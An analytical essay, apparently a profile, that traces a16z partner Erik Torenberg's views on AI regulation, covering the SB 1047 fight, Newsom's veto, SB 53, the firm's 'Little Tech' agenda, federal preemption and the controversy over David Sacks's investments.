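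Labenz had already rejected the charge that the bill was a "cynical ploy to protect industry incumbents from competition". As evidence he mentioned Wiener's other work, such as bills to build more housing and keep bars open later. That work may indicate Wiener's motives, but it doesn't show who would have profited from SB 1047. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. Some critics had assumed in the spring that OpenAI was behind the bill, but OpenAI opposed it in August. Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Calvin complained that he hadn't seen any of the critics who blamed OpenAI admit their mistake.

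Companies that sell safety testing stood to gain from mandatory audits. Critics pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded such a company, Gray Swan, and Hendrycks then said he would give up his stake. Gray Swan fits the Baptists-and-bootleggers pattern better than OpenAI does, but a testing company gaining from audits is very different from large AI companies writing a law to keep out competitors.

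Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 was regulatory capture more forcefully than anyone on Labenz's panels. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and a regressive tax on innovation, because large companies could afford the lawyers to deal with it and startups could not. He also promoted a campaign website, StopSB1047.com, on Wolfe and Lands' podcast episode *SB 1047*. Torenberg did not join the firm until the following April.

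Midha wrote in June, and the August amendments removed several provisions he had criticized, including the perjury penalty and the new division. His argument about the threshold was partly confused. He said that as training became more efficient, developers would need far fewer than 10^26 operations to match the best models, so the law would soon cover small companies. But more efficient training would take those companies further below a fixed threshold. His point made sense only while the bill also covered models of similar performance, and the final text did not. His argument about open models was stronger. He compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for accidents in cars that their owners had modified.

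He instead proposed "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed at people who misuse AI. This would have protected the laboratory in the example more than the startup, which already had no duties under SB 1047. Rules about use can be hard on small firms, depending on how legislators write them. Ball considered AB 2930, another California bill from the same year, worse than SB 1047. He thought that under it, even an electrician who used AI to write bids would have had to produce an impact study.

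Martin Casado, another a16z partner, debated Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, released in June. They had planned to talk mainly about policy but spent the first hour on what AI could become. Casado compared language models to self-driving cars, which were still not cheaper than human drivers after twenty years of improvement and about $100 billion in spending. He argued that most new situations are unusual, so a system that learns from common cases will keep running into trouble. Labenz thought AI might find shortcuts through that complexity, as people do. Someone who shares Casado's expectations has little reason to accept even a small regulatory burden. Torenberg's 2023 argument was mostly about how regulators behave, so it depended less on AI turning out to be ordinary software.

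### The veto and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which thezvi reprinted in full, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He argued that small, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He worried that it would give the public a false sense of security, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

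Newsom's main complaint has little in common with Torenberg's. A law written to address Newsom's complaint could have covered more startups, including the one in the example, whose $2 million model is used in hospitals. The bill's opponents still won. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, described Casado as a particularly forceful voice in a "winning crusade". But OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi had also opposed the bill, and nobody can say whose objections mattered most to Newsom.

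Exactly a year later Newsom signed a successor, *California SB 53* (2025), also by Wiener. It drew on the work of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement, and limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, supported SB 53, which did not create the broad liability for catastrophic harm that had worried him in 2024.

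This history supports Torenberg's side on tactics. In 2023 Labenz warned that fighting modest proposals would bring on heavier regulation, but in California the fight ended in a lighter law. Negotiation also contributed, since Anthropic's suggestions had made SB 1047 milder before the veto. The state still got its foothold, because the largest developers now have legal duties where before they had only made promises. Torenberg's opinions of SB 53 and the veto are not known.

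## His work at Andreessen Horowitz and what changed

Since April 2025, Torenberg has made nearly all his known comments on AI policy on Andreessen Horowitz's own podcast. He had been thinking of starting his own firm. Torenberg recalled in his announcement that when he asked Ben Horowitz how to build the next a16z, Horowitz answered that "the next a16z is…a16z". Andreessen then shaped a job for him that combined investing, media and networks.

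Torenberg invests for the firm and runs its marketing and "ecosystem" departments, which support the companies it has backed, according to his Andreessen Horowitz staff page. Publicity has always been part of the firm's business. Andreessen and Torenberg recalled that it sometimes called itself "a media company that monetizes via investing". When the AI company World Labs launched a product, the firm's New Media team helped make a video and a documentary, organize an event and find influencers, according to a testimonial by World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li that the firm published. So Torenberg's interviews about AI policy are also part of the firm's communications, which he helps lead.

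### Why the firm says startups need their own lobby

"Little Tech" is the firm's name for startups, as opposed to the largest technology companies. In their July 2024 essay, Andreessen and Horowitz argued that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting governments to adopt rules that new competitors can't meet. Torenberg had described a similar fear of gatekeepers in 2023, but now a firm with a large political budget was acting on it. Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who help startups and oppose those who don't, regardless of party or other views.

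In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, an episode posted on 6 September 2025, Torenberg discussed the agenda with two colleagues, Matt Perault and Collin McCune. Perault runs the firm's AI policy work and McCune its government affairs. The transcript labels the host's lines as Torenberg's, but one listing names Guido Appenzeller, another investor at the firm, as the host. The firm's page credits only the guests, Perault and McCune (2025).

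Their practical case is mostly about fixed costs. Suppose complying with a law takes one full-time lawyer, at $300,000 a year. That is 10% of the budget of a startup that spends $3 million a year, but 0.001% of the budget of a company that spends $30 billion. Perault said many of the startups he works with have no chief lawyer or policy staff.

An obvious remedy is to exempt small companies, as SB 1047 did. This doesn't reassure Perault, because when people tell him that a rule would cover only three or five companies, he takes them to be predicting that only three or five will ever build the most advanced models, and his firm wants startups to be among them. But a startup that can spend $100 million on training a model can also afford lawyers to handle compliance. The argument from fixed costs, though strong for a five-person startup, is weak for a company at the frontier. For those companies,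 a16z needs a different argument, such as that a licence would cause delay.

### What Torenberg himself said in September

Torenberg mostly asked short questions. He often said "we" when he meant the firm, even about the agenda, which it had published before he joined. He said he had heard his guests "hammer home" the principle that "we" want a market in which startups can compete, without monopolies or "a cartel-like system". By his account, this meant "smart regulation" rather than no regulation, which could also be destabilizing. He seemed to approve of the firm's position, but this passage is weaker evidence of his own thinking than the claims he defended against Labenz in 2023.

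He spoke more for himself about the danger of misuse. When he asks people what scares them, he said, they mention bioterrorism or cybercrime, and "we seem very far away from that". He was talking about AI making criminals a thousand times more effective, which is a very high bar, but his remark was already too relaxed about cybercrime. In late August 2025 Anthropic had reported that a criminal used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about thirty targets, with AI doing most of the work.

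He then asked whether a future breakthrough might make it insufficient to regulate only how people use AI. Perault said that was conceivable, and that existing law was a good place to start but probably not where policy would end. He referred to an essay by Martin Casado on "marginal risk", meaning the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. He compared rules meant to prevent harm in advance to collecting information about Torenberg, predicting that he might commit a crime, and acting against him before he did.

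The comparison is poor because testing a product before release doesn't involve surveilling anyone, and governments already require it for drugs and aircraft. Torenberg didn't object. He retold Andreessen's joke about a man who takes a problem to the government, gets a lot of regulation and now has two problems. Then he moved on to other subjects.

### Licensing, nuclear power and SB 1047

Perault reminded listeners that officials and companies had recently proposed licences for the most advanced models and an international regime like the one for nuclear energy. He thought few people still wanted a system "where you literally apply for permission from the government". That reasonably described Washington in September 2025, though the permits in the Ban Superintelligence Act have since revived the idea.

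McCune warned that treating AI as America had treated nuclear power would mean losing to China. He said nuclear policy had produced two or three new power plants in fifty years, which nobody had intended. His count is right only for reactors planned after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975. Dozens that were already planned or under construction began operating under the commission. Orders for new reactors also collapsed because electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected and construction costs rose. The example shows that an industry can decline under an agency that was never told to stop it, but not how much of the decline the agency caused.

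Torenberg said people had worried that releasing open models would hand the technology to China, but the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that "they just have it anyways". DeepSeek's success weakens the case for banning their release, because China could clearly build strong models itself. But a particular American model might still give a foreign government or a criminal something they lacked.

He also asked whether the Biden administration had truly believed in the dangers or had seen some political benefit in them. His guests disagreed. McCune thought consumer protection had become a way to raise money, while Perault, who worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2019, thought officials had acted in good faith. Perault said many people in both parties believed government had been "asleep at the wheel" over social media and saw AI as a chance to do better. That view is hard to reconcile with Torenberg's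 2023 account, in which regulators had dominated the social media companies.

Nobody in the September interview mentions SB 1047 by name. The bill came up three weeks earlier, when Torenberg interviewed two partners who had campaigned against it. In the description of that episode, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), the firm gives the subject as the shift "from 'pause AI' to 'win the AI race'" and blames executive orders for chilling innovation. In VoiceRank's chapter list, SB 1047 and "cultural shifts" take up about three minutes, and the risks of open models take up about seven.

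getAbstract's summary, *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), reports the claims that fears of nuclear-like risks from AI drove the bill and that it could have stifled open models. The summary misidentifies the host as Sonal Chokshi, so its other details may also be unreliable. None of these accounts attributes an opinion on the bill to Torenberg.

Glasp's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025) quotes the opening of the episode without naming the speaker, who says that before departing from an approach developed over forty years, "we better have a pretty damn good reason". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants new rules. Whether that is justified depends on how much AI resembles the software of those forty years, a question Casado and Labenz argued about in 2024.

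### What the firm asks of government

The firm's slogan is to regulate use, not development. Perault complained that people hear only the second half. By regulating use, he meant punishing people who use AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. His example was Colorado, which had passed a law requiring companies to decide whether their use of AI was high-risk and, if so, usually to write an assessment of its effects. He preferred an alternative that would have confirmed that using AI to break the state's discrimination law is illegal. That alternative would be much cheaper for a startup. However, a person whom an algorithm unfairly rejects for a job may never find out, and assessments are one way to discover such bias.

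Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, makes a more technical argument in a conversation transcribed by StationLM. He says rules about development have to describe the system being developed, and since AI has no single definition, such rules will be full of loopholes. SB 1047 had partly avoided this by counting computing operations. In the same conversation, Casado says that uncertainty about regulation led an investor to withdraw an offer to a startup, and that the startup would probably fail as a result. He doesn't name the startup, so it's hard to tell how much regulation influenced the decision.

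The other main request is federal preemption of state laws. Fortune (2024) reported that Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, counted about 120 federal proposals on AI in a year and 600 more in 45 states. Most proposals never become law, but a small company would struggle even to keep track of them.

Perault and McCune divide responsibility between Congress and the states differently. Perault would have Congress govern how companies develop AI and leave harmful conduct to the states. McCune wanted a federal framework for models "and hopefully how the models can be used". If Congress displaced state rules on use too, the states would lose much of the role Perault had just given them. Torenberg asked what "we" would like each level of government to do, but he didn't point out the difference or offer an answer.

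Perault also hoped the Constitution would restrain the states. Courts can strike down a state law whose burden on commerce elsewhere clearly exceeds its local benefits, but that test is hard to meet. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the farms were in other states.

Republicans in Congress had proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing many AI laws, but the Senate removed the measure in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The count exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed just before the vote. On a podcast hosted by the partner who ran the firm's marketing, McCune said a few Republican senators had been enough to defeat the measure and blamed poor organization by its supporters. He proposed responses including a donation to Leading the Future, a political fund, and "writing, doing podcasts,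 talking about these things".

The firm's position has moved somewhat. In September Perault listed complicated transparency regimes among the ideas he opposed. In December 2025 the firm published proposals for federal legislation that included a national standard for basic disclosures about models. After spending 2024 trying to stop a state law, it now wanted Congress to pass a federal one. But it still opposed licences and still wanted most legal duties to fall on people who misuse AI. Torenberg did not put his name to the change, and he isn't known to have commented on it.

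### Investments and the defence of David Sacks

Rules on AI would bind companies the firm owns shares in. Some, including OpenAI and xAI, are large developers that are hard to describe as Little Tech. Others make consumer products. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, Johnston (2026) surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including a business that runs fake social media accounts for advertisers, a company that wants to normalize cheating with AI, and companion apps that Johnston linked to suicide. Johnston discussed these alongside the firm's political work, such as helping to launch a $100 million political fund and pushing for an executive order against state AI laws.

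The firm answers that its interests match the public's. Perault said its funds last ten years, so it would lose money if people came to distrust AI. It therefore has a reason to oppose frauds that would discredit the whole industry. It has much less reason to oppose harms to strangers that never affect a portfolio company's sales. Johnston's examples also test the slogan about use, because most concern what a finished product does to people. If a16z means what it says, it should accept strict enforcement against some of its own companies.

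David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, faced a similar conflict in the White House. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still had hundreds of investments in those fields. Ethics waivers let him serve, but in Michigan Public (2025), the law professor Kathleen Clark called them a sham and "like a presidential pardon in advance". NonZero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* was also critical but noted that the *Times* had not alleged anything illegal.

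Investors and executives defended Sacks in public. Gizmodo (2025) reported that Andreessen compared him to the capable businesspeople who once volunteered for government service "for a dollar a day". Axios journalist Dan Primack argued that almost any active venture capitalist would own something affected by AI policy. Gizmodo replied that the job did not have to go to a venture capitalist.

A December 2025 post attributed to Torenberg also defended Sacks and stressed the benefits of "skin in the game". The attribution is unconfirmed, and Gizmodo's round-up of Sacks's defenders doesn't mention Torenberg. His staff page credits him on an interview with Sacks, but that shows only that the firm gave Sacks a platform.

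The argument deserves an answer whoever made it. People with their own money at stake tend to know a field well, and they suffer if they misjudge it. But an official who invests in AI only partly has skin in the game, because they gain when rules are light, while other people bear most of the harm if the rules are too light. Casado had been more cautious in 2024, when he told Fortune's conference that he hoped academics and technologists would be the ones to inform policymakers.

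### His record in 2026

Torenberg's main known writing about AI in 2026 is about education. On 22 September, he announced a private school in San Francisco for people who have just left high school, in *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy* (Torenberg, 2026). He wrote that the internet made it possible to know anything and that "AI makes it possible to do anything". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the founding partners, and students may get to work at them. The school doesn't bind the firm to any policy, but it shows that a firm that campaigns for Little Tech also has plenty of reasons to stay on good terms with its largest rivals.

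He has no known statement on Trump's June 2026 order about voluntary access to new models, or on that year's AI security incidents. His only known remarks on preemption are the questions he asked in September 2025. Some of the firm's interviews about AI rules are credited to other people. For example, *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, an interview with Steven Sinofsky, is credited to Theo Jaffee and Sofia Puccini.

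### A changed opinion or a changed job?

In 2023 Torenberg said he supported self-regulation. He didn't bring it up in the September 2025 interview, but Perault criticized the voluntary commitments of 2023 because a few large companies had negotiated them without including startups. That is a different complaint from the Trojan horse argument. Torenberg didn't object, but that isn't enough to show that he had stopped supporting voluntary standards.

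His language about capture did change, from talk of a war and a gatekeeper in 2023 to talk of monopolies and cartels in 2025. The later language is closer to the economics of capture and easier to defend, and it is also the firm's standard message. He was still interested in his opponents' motives, as his question about the Biden administration shows.

The biggest difference is who was there to disagree with him. In 2023, Labenz repeatedly challenged Torenberg's claims, and Torenberg made concessions. In September 2025, both guests worked for Torenberg's firm, and when McCune accused "the doomer crowd or the safety crowd" of using their "tentacles" to defeat the moratorium, nobody defended them. Labenz questioned Perault separately in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, including about the thresholds at which rules should apply.

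Torenberg still talked with people who worry about AI. In October 2025 he interviewed Labenz about whether AI progress was slowing, and he and Horowitz interviewed Sam Altman. The chapter list of the Altman interview, which a16z published, includes about three and a half minutes on safety.

He has only slightly clarified what he wants from government. The phrase "smart regulation" is more conciliatory than a warning about a Trojan horse, but almost anyone could endorse it, and he didn't name a rule he would accept. In 2023 he had already said that regulating too much was more dangerous than regulating too little, which leaves room for some rules, and nothing he said in 2025 contradicts that.

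His new job explains most of these differences. A partner who interviews colleagues for the firm's podcast has good reasons to say "we", use the firm's vocabulary and leave the details to its policy staff, whether or not his own views have changed. Better evidence of a change of mind would be a statement that carried some risk for him, such as support for a duty that a16z opposes, or a reply to the product liability question he left unanswered in 2023.
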